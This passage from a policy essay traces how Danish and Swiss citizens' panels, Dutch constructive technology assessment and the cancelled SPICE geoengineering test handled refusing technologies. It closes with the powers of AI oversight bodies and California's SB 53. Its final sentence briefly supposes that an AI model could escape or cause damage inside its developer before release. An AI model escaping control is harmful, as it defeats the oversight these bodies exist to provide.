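In 1989 a second panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill insects and bacteria in food. Parliament then adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark has kept to it. The Danes were refusing to deploy a technology that already existed and that other countries were using. An expert committee of three international agencies had concluded in 1980 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe to eat, so the Danish decision cannot have rested on a scientific consensus that the food was dangerous. Denmark also probably gave up little, because a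 small country with good refrigeration could keep most food fresh in other ways. The exception for spices was reasonable because they often carry bacteria, and the usual alternative was to fumigate them with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer.

The Danish parliament had restricted gene technology before any panel met, so the panels may not deserve credit for both decisions, even though each followed a conference. In the summer of 1986 parliament banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment, and the environment minister could waive the ban only "in special cases". The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* called the law unique because other countries had not acted through their parliaments. The 1987 panel was therefore advising legislators who already distrusted the technology. In those years a majority in parliament also regularly outvoted the centre-right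 government on environmental questions.

The 1986 law did not regulate research, however, so it could not have settled whether the state should pay for experiments on animals. It did not apply to irradiated food either. Parliament had not yet taken a position on either subject when the panels gave their opinions, so these are the subjects on which the panels are most likely to have made a difference. My guess is that they helped a sympathetic majority decide sooner and more firmly.

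In a survey that Heierbacher reports, 75 percent of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 percent of those who knew the method thought it sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives in parliament. The board's reports often arrived years before parliament took up an issue, or a few months after it had decided. But Heierbacher says one conference was part of the reason Denmark banned compulsory blood tests for job applicants in 1992.

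The panels did not object to everything, which makes their refusals more informative. In March 1999, when European consumers were turning against genetically modified (GM) food, a panel of 14 Danes considered the subject for four days and declined to recommend a complete ban (Gakhal and Chen, 2020, *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*). The panel saw few or no direct advantages in GM food at the time but thought some might emerge. It wanted very strict regulation, protection against monopolies, and more public research money so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers. Gakhal and Chen found no information on whether any of these recommendations became policy.

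### The Swiss forum of 1999

Three months later a Swiss panel considered the same subject and favoured a halt. TA-SWISS, a technology assessment centre that the Swiss parliament had set up in 1992, organised the panel. It followed the Danish model, except that the panel was twice as large, to represent the country's language regions, and did not have to reach a consensus. Swiss governments rule by compromise among all the large parties, and the organisers thought the word "consensus" would put people off, so they called the event a PubliForum.

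Feelings were still raw from a popular vote in June 1998, when about two thirds of voters rejected campaigners' proposal to ban the release of GM plants, all GM animals, and patents on either. Skorupinski, Baranzke and colleagues (2007), in *Consensus Conferences*, interviewed people who had taken part in the forum, and some thought voters had wanted to protect medical research but had little interest in GM food. Unlike a vote on the whole package, the forum could show that difference.

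TA-SWISS chose 28 citizens for its panel. It asked about 230 people to serve as experts; 79 agreed, and the citizens picked 18 of them. Seven of the 18 were scientists, four came from campaigning organisations and three from industry. A supervising committee of people from industry, science, government, the media and campaigning groups was supposed to provide neutral fact sheets, but its members quarrelled so much over the wording that they gave the panel separate sheets for and against. This worked rather well, because the citizens quickly saw where the two sides disagreed.

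Some industry representatives on the committee also used shared meals during the preparatory weekends to "enlighten" citizens who seemed unconvinced. Committee members later thought the attempt had backfired. During the hearings, one expert complained that the citizens were asking the wrong questions. The interviews took place five years after the forum, so the details may have become exaggerated, but several people remembered that remark.

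The panel recommended a moratorium on producing and marketing GM organisms but wanted research, especially public research, to continue. The majority refused to count jobs as an ethical argument for the technology. It would have accepted hunger in poor countries as one if GM crops had helped to solve the problem and there had been no other way.

The panel voted 15 to 13 for the moratorium. The citizens had agreed to keep the count secret, but one of them revealed it when the panel presented its report, which greatly annoyed the others. If two supporters had changed sides, the panel would have opposed the moratorium, and a different panel of 28 citizens might well have done so.

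### From a five-year halt to 2030

Others soon supported the idea of halting commercial use while allowing research. In May 2000 the government's ethics committee on gene technology outside human medicine, the ECNH (2000), opposed a legal ban on releasing GM organisms, but a majority favoured a moratorium on commercial releases. Campaigners tried to write a moratorium into the Gene Technology Act of 2003. When parliament refused, they collected signatures for a popular initiative, according to the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of gene technology. The president of the farmers' union backed the initiative, arguing that farmers had no reason to grow something nobody wanted to buy.

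The government opposed the initiative. According to a Swiss Parliament file, it argued that the new act already required a permit for every GM crop and protected farmers who did not grow them. It also feared that the initiative would harm Switzerland's reputation as a place for research. On 27 November 2005, 55.7 percent of voters approved the initiative, with a majority in every canton.

The forum's influence on the vote is hard to judge. Its verdict closely resembled what voters approved six years later, but the campaigners, the farmers and a series of European food scandals drew much more public attention than the forum's 28 citizens in Bern.

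The new article in the constitution barred GM plants and seeds from Swiss farming, forestry and gardening for five years, along with GM farm animals. The government interpreted it as not covering animal feed. Researchers could still work with GM plants in laboratories and, with a permit, in open fields. According to the Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a message from the federal government to parliament, the five years were meant to give scientists time to study the crops' risks and potential, and the authorities time to write good rules to protect conventional farming.

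Switzerland's national research programme NFP 59 spent about 12 million francs on some 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. Opponents wrecked part of a trial of GM wheat in 2008, and guarding the wheat trials cost more than three quarters as much as the research. In 2012 the programme's leaders reported that they had found no harm to health or the environment from GM plants. They thought that GM and conventional crops could coexist in Switzerland, but expected the varieties then available to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit.

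By then parliament had already prolonged the moratorium once to wait for these results. Having received them, it prolonged the moratorium again.

| Decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, November 2005 | November 2010 | Study the crops and write rules for growing them |
| Parliament, March 2010 | November 2013 | Wait for the research programme |
| Parliament, March 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition, and the market value of GM-free farming |
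| Parliament, June 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| Parliament, March 2022 | December 2025 | Unanswered questions about gene editing |
| Parliament, June 2025 | December 2030 | More time for a law on gene-edited plants |

In 2016 the Swiss government proposed rules for growing GM crops, including special zones and detailed provisions to keep them apart from other fields. Parliament clearly rejected the plan in 2017. It also deleted an instruction, in force since the moratorium's previous extension, for the government to write such rules while the moratorium lasted.

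A parliamentary committee first suggested making the latest extension two years, and the government asked for five. The lower house backed five years by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, 2025). In the upper house, nobody voted against and two members abstained, according to Swissinfo.

### Gene-edited crops

When voters approved the moratorium, genetic engineers mostly modified plants by inserting foreign genes. Since 2012 they have also been able to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to make small changes that might have arisen naturally. The Bundesrat decided that plants edited this way are legally GM organisms, so the moratorium covers them. In 2021 it still considered the data and experience too limited to exempt any of them.

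Parliament wanted to move faster on plants from new breeding technologies than on older genetically modified plants. In 2022 it ordered the government to draft an approval procedure for the newer plants by mid-2024. *Parlament beschliesst Ausnahme für neue Verfahren im Gentech-Moratorium*, by the main Swiss business federation, economiesuisse, welcomed the order as an important step. The government published its draft, the *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien*, in April 2025. Under the draft, a breeder would get a permit more easily if the authorities had already examined the environmental risks of a comparable plant and found them acceptable.

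Campaigners and farmers objected for different reasons. In its statement *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025), the Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, the main campaign against GM farming, called for the existing act to also cover gene editing. The farmers' union thought the hurdles were so high that nobody could realistically use the plants in the near future, according to the newspaper article *Rösti will Gentechpflanzen in der Schweiz zulassen*.

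The European Union then moved faster. Its parliament gave final approval to new rules in June 2026, and they have since come into force. Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, explains that plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced now count as conventional and need no risk assessment. Sellers must label the seed and enter the variety in a public database, but the food needs no label. Plants with more extensive changes still need a permit.

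This makes the Swiss refusal harder to maintain. Switzerland gets much of its seed from abroad, especially from the EU. A laboratory can detect an inserted foreign gene with 99.9 percent certainty, but standard tests cannot tell whether a small mutation came from CRISPR or arose by chance. Swiss authorities can keep edited varieties out of the fields by reading the labels on seed bags. It is harder to keep them out of imported flour or sauces, which carry no such label and in which a test may find nothing. Bruno Studer, a plant breeder, argues in ETH Zürich's *Bruno Studer, wann kommen in der Schweiz trockentolerante CRISPR-Nutzpflanzen auf den Acker?* (2026) that separate Swiss rules would add bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange plant material with other countries.

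Nobody can get a permit to sell gene-edited seed to Swiss farmers before the end of 2030 unless parliament passes the new law first.

### Whether a renewable moratorium keeps the choice open

Supporters of the moratorium can point out that it preserves the choice between growing GM crops and not growing them, whereas growing them might not. If the moratorium ended, farmers could plant GM maize the following spring, but a gene that has spread to wild plants or neighbours' seed may be impossible to remove. Swiss producers can also use GM-free farming as a selling point only while nearly all of them practise it.

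Research has also continued. Agroscope, the federal agricultural research centre, has applied to test potatoes carrying a blight-resistance gene, according to the Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Die Schweiz kann anders!* (2026), which opposes the trial as expensive and useless. The same magazine cites a report by the federal environment office that only three gene-edited plants were on the market worldwide, two kinds of maize and a Japanese tomato. If that is right, Swiss farmers have so far missed very little by waiting for gene editing.

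The extensions have had wide support. In the government's consultation of 2020 and 2021, 80 percent of the 116 cantons, parties and organisations that took a position favoured another extension, including all 25 cantons that replied. Opponents could have forced a popular vote on any of the extensions by collecting 50,000 signatures, but none have done so.

The case against the Swiss moratorium is that it has drifted into a ban. economiesuisse, in *Gentech-Moratorium*, calls the extension to 2030 an exaggerated form of precaution that forbids a technology without clear scientific proof of harm. The moratorium is formally temporary but has lasted 21 years, so its temporary status is little comfort to a plant breeder with a career to plan or investors to satisfy. Trials also lose much of their purpose if farmers may not grow the resulting crops. In an early study, Coleman Brantschen found two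 camps with opposed interests and moral views, and doubted that the moratorium would last long enough to settle their conflict. The conflict remains unsettled, although the moratorium has lasted four times as long as planned.

I think the critics are wrong that there was no decision. The Swiss parliament has voted five times to extend the moratorium, most recently by large majorities, and each time the moratorium would have lapsed without a vote. The promoters lost every time, even though a halt with an end date might be expected to favour them because they need only wait.

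The critics have a better case about the conditions for ending the moratorium. In 2005 its two stated purposes were research and rules. The research found no harm, and parliament rejected the rules. The remaining reasons were that most people did not want the crops and that farmers profited from not growing them. Those are respectable reasons for a democracy to refuse something, but no further study of risk could address them. Switzerland's academies of science and its universities seem to have recognized this, as they declined to take a side in the consultation, observing that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. The government's biosafety experts opposed the extension, while its ethics committee supported it.

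Switzerland's halt on older GM crops is more accurately described as a ban that parliament reviews every few years. "Moratorium" still fits the halt on gene-edited crops, because the government has drafted conditions for ending it.

### How Denmark and Flanders lost their public bodies

The Danish board lasted about 25 years as a public body. In 2011, after it had held more than 20 consensus conferences, the government ended that status and cut its subsidy to zero. Leonhard Hennen and Linda Nierling examine the closure in the Institut für Technikfolgenabschätzung und Systemanalyse's *TA as an Institutionalized Practice* (2015). The research ministry said that it needed the money for strategic research, and that the board did not do research. This was true, but the board had not done research during the decades when the ministry funded it either.

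The Danish Board of Technology Foundation, a private non-profit, took over the name and the methods. It still organises citizens' panels. The old governors could choose a subject because they thought it important, but the foundation also has to find a client who wants the answer and will pay for the project. Few clients will pay to find out whether the country should do without their product.

The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, closed its own Institute Society and Technology at about the same time. Members argued that a parliament should not fund research, and the institute's former director, Robby Berloznik, recalled a belief that researchers elsewhere were already doing the same work. The Danish board had lost its funding for the opposite reason, that it did not do research. Technology assessment falls between research and political advice, so a government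 looking for savings can say that it belongs in someone else's budget.

In explaining the two closures, Hennen and Nierling emphasize a lack of supporters, which had also left the OTA vulnerable in 1995. They do not trace either closure to a particular verdict. Critics of how the Danish board managed its public role thought its formal ties to parliament had kept its profile low, so few people outside missed it. Berloznik said of his own institute that independence "means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble".

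## Constructive technology assessment in the Netherlands and a cancelled British climate experiment

The American, Danish and Flemish assessment bodies all advised from outside the projects they studied. In the 1980s, Dutch policymakers tried instead to make assessment part of the design process. They had concluded that ordinary assessment was failing because it helped governments regulate technologies that were already designed, but seldom changed the technologies themselves.

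### A policy of embedding technology

In a 1984 memorandum, the Dutch government called for technology assessment that would help people work out what they needed from new technologies and bring those needs into decisions along the way. Two years later it set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). According to Schot, the founding decree required NOTA to study the consequences of a technology as early as possible, "with the purpose to embed technology" in society. Studying a technology early makes it easier to consider refusing it, but the stated purpose assumes that society will adopt it. NOTA's own working definition mentioned only identifying and evaluating consequences for decision-makers, so its staff were presumably free to reach a negative conclusion.

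NOTA recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1 percent of its money on assessment from the start. It also ran a project, PRISMA, that encouraged companies to prevent pollution instead of filtering it at the end of the pipe. Several companies changed their designs, and the ministries responsible for clean technology shifted their own programmes towards prevention. But PRISMA came to focus on small improvements that companies could adopt easily. The more radical designs, which would have required talks with environmental groups, never appeared.

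After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA was told to focus on parliament and public debate. It became the Rathenau Institute, and in 1993 it organised a Danish-style consensus conference on genetically altered animals. Constructive assessment had lost its main public sponsor within about six years, though academics and some government programmes kept using it.

### Demands, protected trials and meetings

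Schot and Rip distinguish three strategies for influencing a technology as it develops. One is technology forcing, in which a government sets a demand that existing products cannot meet and leaves companies to find a way. In 1990, for example, California told the largest carmakers that 2 percent of the cars they sold there in 1998 had to produce no exhaust, although none of them had an electric car that many people wanted. This strategy comes fairly close to refusal, because the government also announces which designs it will no longer accept. It works only if the government keeps the requirement in place, and California dropped its 1998 requirement in 1996 after the carmakers objected.

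Another strategy, strategic niche management, temporarily protects a new technology from ordinary competition so that people can try it in real use. A town might run a few subsidised electric buses and find out what drivers, passengers and regulators would have to change. Schot and Geels explain in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* that supporters expected well-made niches to become building blocks for much wider change. A small trial is also easy to end, which fits Collingridge's advice to choose mistakes that people can correct. But unless the organisers decide beforehand what result would end the subsidy, people who benefit from the trial may lobby to keep it going.

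The remaining strategy is to create regular meeting places for developers and the people their work affects, which Schot and Rip call "loci for alignment". An outside body, such as an assessment agency or a consumer group, usually has to organise these meetings because companies and ministries have no established place for them. The developers have to attend. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic jams and produced several workable plans, but no traffic engineers took part. Schot therefore thinks the workshops missed the essential purpose of constructive assessment.

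He proposes judging an exercise by whether participants anticipate social effects, whether they treat designing a technology and designing the society around it as one task, and what they learn. He distinguishes a first level of learning, in which people find out what customers and regulators currently want, from a second, in which they question those wants. Only the second level gives participants much reason to ask whether to build the technology at all.

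### Meat substitutes

The Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993, was supposed to use constructive assessment throughout. Its founders estimated that production and consumption would have to use natural resources 10 to 50 times more efficiently over the next fifty years. In practice, most of its projects involved only technology developers. The managers felt they had to offer promising technical options to businesses, which were the only source of long-term funding.

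A project on new protein foods was the exception. Several ministries, the food company Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist-Brocades supported it. Its participants had to find out whether companies could make protein foods appealing enough to replace meat and so reduce the environmental damage from meat production. Representatives of universities, supermarkets, marketing organisations, manufacturers, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times.

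In Future Images for Consumers, a method from the consumer research institute SWOKA, each party described how it imagined people using the new foods. Some organisations spoke for future consumers and for the environment, while the people designing the foods tried to agree on what a good product would be like. They negotiated over taste, values and how shoppers would probably react at first. A solution had to solve the problems consumers saw as well as those manufacturers saw.

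The meetings produced a document with minimum standards for meat substitutes, an account of the likely market and a list of next steps. They also showed that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, which redirected their research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes on some of the options. Members of the consumer and environmental groups felt better equipped to deal with biotechnology afterwards.

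Three meetings achieved quite a lot, and a report to parliament would probably not have changed any product's texture. But Schot points out that the participants never discussed food values and always worked towards consensus. If they had discussed food values, they might have asked whether people could eat less meat or more beans, which would require no new product. The question they were given was based on the assumption that the alternative to meat would be a manufactured product.

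### A harbour that might not be needed

Schot treats one Dutch exercise that did address need as constructive assessment in practice, although it was not designed that way. The government had recently forced through an unpopular freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany. In April 1996, hoping to avoid another quarrel, it set aside a year for public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour. VERM, a separate organisation, ran public discussions, workshops, expert meetings and telephone interviews before anyone drew up a formal plan.

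Participants' estimates of the extra land required ranged from 2,000 hectares to none. VERM concluded that participants generally agreed on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. The environmental and other campaigning groups disagreed, arguing that companies were using the existing harbour wastefully because it was cheaper to expand than to clean up polluted land. Many senior officials and industry representatives had stayed out of the open discussions and saved their comments for later. In a survey, 71 percent of participants said citizens had had little influence on the outcome.

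The government decided to build the harbour and ordered studies of whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Schot says the studies would never have happened without the debate. Participants had proposed new ferries, underground pipelines for goods and buses that carried bicycles to new nature areas. These ideas were useful to people who accepted the new harbour, but didn't address the objection that the existing one was big enough.

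### Whether developers would discuss not building

The harbour illustrates the main criticism of constructive assessment, that it is used to decide how to build a technology and seldom whether to build it. Schot hopes that developers will stop dismissing resistance as technophobia and take it as "a signal that further work is needed" on the design. That is more respectful, but it treats every objection as a request for a better version. Some people object to a technology's purpose, and no redesign will satisfy them.

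The method depends on developers taking part, which makes this worse. A company can send its engineers to a meeting about taste and texture at little risk. If it expected participants to recommend cancelling the product, it could stay away, and then by Schot's standard there would be no constructive assessment. Organisers who want companies to attend have a reason to keep cancellation off the agenda. Opponents also take a risk by attending, because Schot wants proponents and opponents to share responsibility for the result. A campaigner who has helped improve a product will find it awkward to oppose it later. Schot himself cites research by Jelsma and Wynne, who found that attempts to settle technological disputes often severely restrict discussion of alternatives that do without the technology.

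Defenders of constructive technology assessment can reply that early influence on a design achieves more than an unused veto. The bodies that advised parliaments had no veto, whereas PRISMA led some companies to design for less pollution. Schot also recommends flexible designs that let people defer or alter choices, such as a waste disposal site whose builders made it possible to reduce the risks later. Such a design leaves some possibility of refusal after construction starts.

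This is a good reply when the harm depends on the details of the design, as it did with factory pollution. It is much weaker when a technology would do harm by working as intended, or when people disagree about whether anyone should have it.

None of the exercises Schot describes ended with developers abandoning a technology. He chose his cases to illustrate the method, so they cannot show how often that happens, and a company that drops an idea after a meeting may leave no record of it. Still, Schot advocated the method and would have had good reason to mention such a success.

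### Responsible innovation

Around 2010, some European researchers and officials began to promote "responsible innovation", which draws on constructive assessment but is also meant to examine the purposes of research. Ethical review usually covers how researchers treat people, animals and genetic material. In *Responsible Research and Innovation*, Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012) also want people to ask "why do it, who will benefit and how?" before the work begins, and want the public to help choose the goals.

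Officials had more than one reason to like the idea. At a workshop in Brussels in May 2011, Octavi Quintana of the European Commission said that dialogue made it easier to understand "the potential obstacles and to work on them". An official promoting a technology may well count public opposition among those obstacles. Owen and his colleagues warned against using responsible innovation merely to speed up policies governments had already chosen.

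Parliamentary technology assessment was moving in a similar direction. According to *Technology Assessment for Parliaments* (Bütschi and Almeida, 2016), policymakers now wanted help designing innovations that would avoid harm and still produce growth, rather than advice mainly on limiting risks. An adviser with that assignment can suggest many improvements to a technology but will find it harder to recommend against developing it at all.

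The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder of applied science, took up responsible innovation because it was funding more potentially controversial work, such as synthetic biology. For *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) interviewed people involved in the policy and found that the word "innovation" helped reassure scientists who feared that social scientists had come to block their work. However, the council's first serious trial of responsible innovation concerned an experiment that never took place.

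### A balloon and two baths of water

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather, where they reflect sunlight. The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE), led by Matthew Watson, an earth scientist at the University of Bristol, studied whether people could do the same deliberately. One group looked for suitable particles, another used computer models to study the climate effects, and a third, under the Cambridge engineer Hugh Hunt, worked on a hose that a balloon would hold 20 kilometres up.

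Hunt's group wanted to test a balloon and hose one kilometre above a deserted field, a twentieth of that height. They planned to pump 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls, up the hose and measure how the balloon and its tether moved. The water would not have affected the climate, but the test would have been Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology.

The project came out of a "sandpit" in March 2010, a week-long event where researchers who may never have met devise projects and compete for money. The organisers invited the head of Friends of the Earth Scotland to raise ethical questions, but chose only two social scientists to take part. A senior academic who attended told Murphy and colleagues that the ethical discussion got lost. Wider scrutiny came up "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded". The EPSRC then decided that the balloon test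 would have to pass a stage gate, a checkpoint that companies use to decide whether to keep spending on a new product. Some AI companies have since set thresholds for their models that work similarly.

Richard Owen wrote the criteria, and Phil Macnaghten, a sociologist, chaired the panel. Its other members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, another sociologist and Duncan McLaren, the environmental campaigner who had spoken at the sandpit. The panel members were independent of the SPICE team, but Macnaghten and Owen had both promoted responsible innovation inside the EPSRC and were now trying out their own method. The panel interviewed the team on 15 June 2011. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) lists the criteria and the results.

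| What the team had to show | Result |
|---|---|
| The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team could explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Pass pending |
| The team had described possible future uses and their effects, and had a way to review them as new information emerged | Pass pending |
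| The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses | Pass pending |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria, and the balloon would have flown. The other three required the team to discuss what the hose was for. But none of the five addressed whether anyone should develop the technology. The last criterion required only a way of learning what people thought, so the team could have met it even if everyone they consulted had been opposed.

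### What "pass pending" meant

A panel member later explained the verdict to Murphy and colleagues. The panel and the EPSRC had agreed that failing one criterion meant failing the whole review. The rule was strict on paper, but it put pressure on the panel to choose "pass pending" over "fail". The member took "pass pending" to mean that the team would pass if it produced further work that was good enough.

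The day after the review, however, Watson wrote on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the team had passed, "pending some further effort" to consult more widely, communicate better and study the broader context (*Stagegate review*, 2011). He thought the panel had been rigorous and fair. On 14 September two of the universities and one of the funders announced that the test would probably take place within months, and cited the stage gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly.

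More than fifty organisations signed a petition against the test. Campaigners feared that research on cooling the planet would give politicians an excuse to put off cutting emissions. Hunt did not want anyone to use the technology either, but he compared it to chemotherapy, which nobody would choose except to avoid something worse. He found it frightening that people did not even want to explore the subject. Both arguments were about a decision to cool the planet, and the water test could have made that decision only slightly more or less likely.

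The funders postponed the test at the end of September. According to The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011), the panel had recommended this and the scientists supported it. Watson expected talks with environmental groups, but found that they were wary and would take part only if nobody could present their attendance as an endorsement. Opponents who take part in constructive assessment face the same risk.

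In November, Macnaghten and Owen published their own criticisms of the process in *Nature*. The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011) quotes them as saying that the framework should have existed before the project did, and that nobody should have announced a date before the team had met the criteria. Watson mostly agreed, but complained that the team had needed clearer warning of the gate.

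### Why the team cancelled the test

On 16 May 2012 Watson announced that the project's partners had jointly cancelled the test. He gave his own reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). No international agreement governed such research, and he thought even a harmless demonstration was somewhat premature. Many of his colleagues disagreed, pointing out that aircraft able to spread sulphur dioxide already existed, so the hose would not create a new capability.

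His second reason was a patent application. Hunt, his Cambridge colleague Chris Burgoyne and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised at the sandpit, had applied to patent the delivery system before anyone proposed SPICE. The team had since agreed not to profit from the project. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the funders knew about the possible conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant, but Watson and others learned the details only a year into the work. The applicants said they wanted to protect the idea, not make money from it, and nobody accused them of wrongdoing. Even so, opponents could easily have used the application to suggest a financial motive.

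Watson also explained that resolving these issues would take more time than the project had. The test was meant to supply measurements for computer models, and the measurements would become less useful as the project neared its end, so postponing the test any further amounted to cancelling it.

Members of the team stressed different causes. Watson called the patent conflict a decisive factor, according to *A charter for geoengineering*. Hunt told Physics World, in *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, that the EPSRC had still not given its approval and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". These accounts are compatible, because the gate caused a delay and the patent dispute made the delay harder to end. Without the gate, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011 as planned, and the patent would have become an embarrassment afterwards. The lack of international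 rules probably mattered less to the timing, because everyone had known about it from the start, but it gave Watson a reason not to fight for the test.

The panel never met again to judge whether the team had satisfied the remaining criteria, so nobody with the authority to refuse the test ever refused it. When the EPSRC reported on the project in October 2012, it cited responsible innovation in support of the cancellation, although the press release a year earlier had cited it in support of going ahead. The EPSRC could have enforced a refusal because it controlled the money, but it had also chosen and funded the project, and a delay spared it from judging its own decision.

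The refusal also covered only one outdoor test, and the team continued its laboratory work and computer modelling. This narrow scope had made one panel member uncomfortable. He told Murphy and colleagues that he had expected to review a climate technology and found himself reviewing a balloon. The test was cheap, safe and easy to reverse, so by Collingridge's standards there was little reason to stop it. The better argument for stopping was that each successful step would make the next seem more normal, but a panel that judges one step at a time is badly placed to consider that.

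Members of the public made a similar distinction. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports that almost all the people consulted were willing to let the test proceed as research, but very few were fully comfortable with using particles to cool the climate. Macnaghten reports that in seven further discussion groups, some people doubted that any experiment could reveal the side effects before full use. If they are right, a series of gates cannot work as intended for this technology, because no small test can supply the evidence needed at the final gate.

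### Public money for outdoor tests since SPICE

British public funding for climate engineering has since grown. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-funded body for ambitious and risky research, is spending £56.8 million, about 35 times the SPICE grant, on a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. The programme's planned outdoor work includes brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef and flying drones through volcanic emissions.

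ARIA says only one of its projects has so far used its funding for an outdoor experiment. In early 2026, researchers at Cambridge Bay in northern Canada pumped seawater onto sea ice to see whether it would freeze and thicken the ice. ARIA expects some later experiments may take place in Britain, but it had not chosen any British sites when it answered a request for information about them.

ARIA set up an independent oversight committee in late 2024, before any of these experiments began, and so avoided one of the main faults of the SPICE gate. The committee reviews each plan for outdoor work and may advise against funding it unless the researchers make changes. ARIA's *Oversight and governance* says that the agency makes the final decision, but lets the committee comment on it publicly. The committee therefore cannot stop an experiment, though its comments can make ignoring its advice embarrassing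 for ARIA. It sent its recommendations on the sea-ice work on 9 December 2025, and the agency replied nine days later, shortly before the experiments were due to start.

The committee must also check that local people had a meaningful part in designing an experiment, according to ARIA's *Community engagement*. This requirement resembles Dutch constructive assessment and has a similar limit. People who live near a site can reasonably judge noise, safety and damage to wildlife, but if a government used the technology, it could change the weather for people on other continents whom nobody had consulted.

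The international rules that Watson found missing in 2012 still do not exist. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling or who would control it. ARIA paid for two studies of how negotiations over these questions might go. In both, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and the negotiators often overlooked the scientific experts.

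## What today's AI oversight bodies are allowed to refuse

Most public bodies that examine advanced AI can advise but not veto, like ARIA's oversight committee, and some have even less power. They can report that a model is dangerous, but its developer decides what to do about it. The main exception is the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to force a model off the European market. The US government may also have blocked some models, but privately and without a published rule.

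### Testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding document gave it the jobs of testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research and sharing information. The document also stated that the institute was not a regulator, and the institute later said it took no responsibility for companies' decisions to release the models it tested. The mandate does not stop its staff from asking whether a capability should exist, but the government hired them to measure what models can do, such as how much a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and left the conclusions to ministers and companies.

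The institute can test only what companies agree to share, usually around the time of release. In late 2024, for instance, British and American testers examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 shortly before release. The companies had already built both models, so a bad result could only have affected their deployment. But companies have less reason to hide things from an institute that cannot stop them, and such concealment was one worry of those who opposed an assessor's veto in 1969.

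The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. He instructed it to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing, evaluate national security risks, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by foreign governments. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Lutnick's instructions gave it no power to block a release. Its staff could still find a model dangerous, but it would be awkward for them to conclude that nobody should build a capability while their office defends American companies against foreign rules.

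The US government may refuse more than these instructions suggest. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He wrote that the agency occasionally slows them down and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, but did not name the models or the legal power involved.

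If he is right, American officials have refused to let companies deploy models they had already built. VandeHei approved, and pointed out that no federal agency other than the NSA has the staff and skill to test the best models for such dangers. That is a good reason to involve the NSA but a weaker reason to keep the criteria secret, because without them Congress cannot tell whether officials are stopping the right models or have ever considered asking a company not to train one.

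### Panels that summarise the evidence

Governments at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. They rely mainly on published research and what companies choose to disclose, and their mandate excludes policy recommendations.

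The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may consider only non-military uses, which excludes some capabilities that a government might most want its rivals to forgo. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026.

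Both panels follow a rule much like the OTA's practice of never recommending anything, but the OTA also set out options, and for missile defence one option was not to deploy. A panel could still contribute to a refusal by reporting that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system. The panel would depend on developers to publish the evidence in time and on governments to conclude that the system should not be built.

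### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those earning over $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are useful because a model can escape or cause damage inside a company before it reaches customers.

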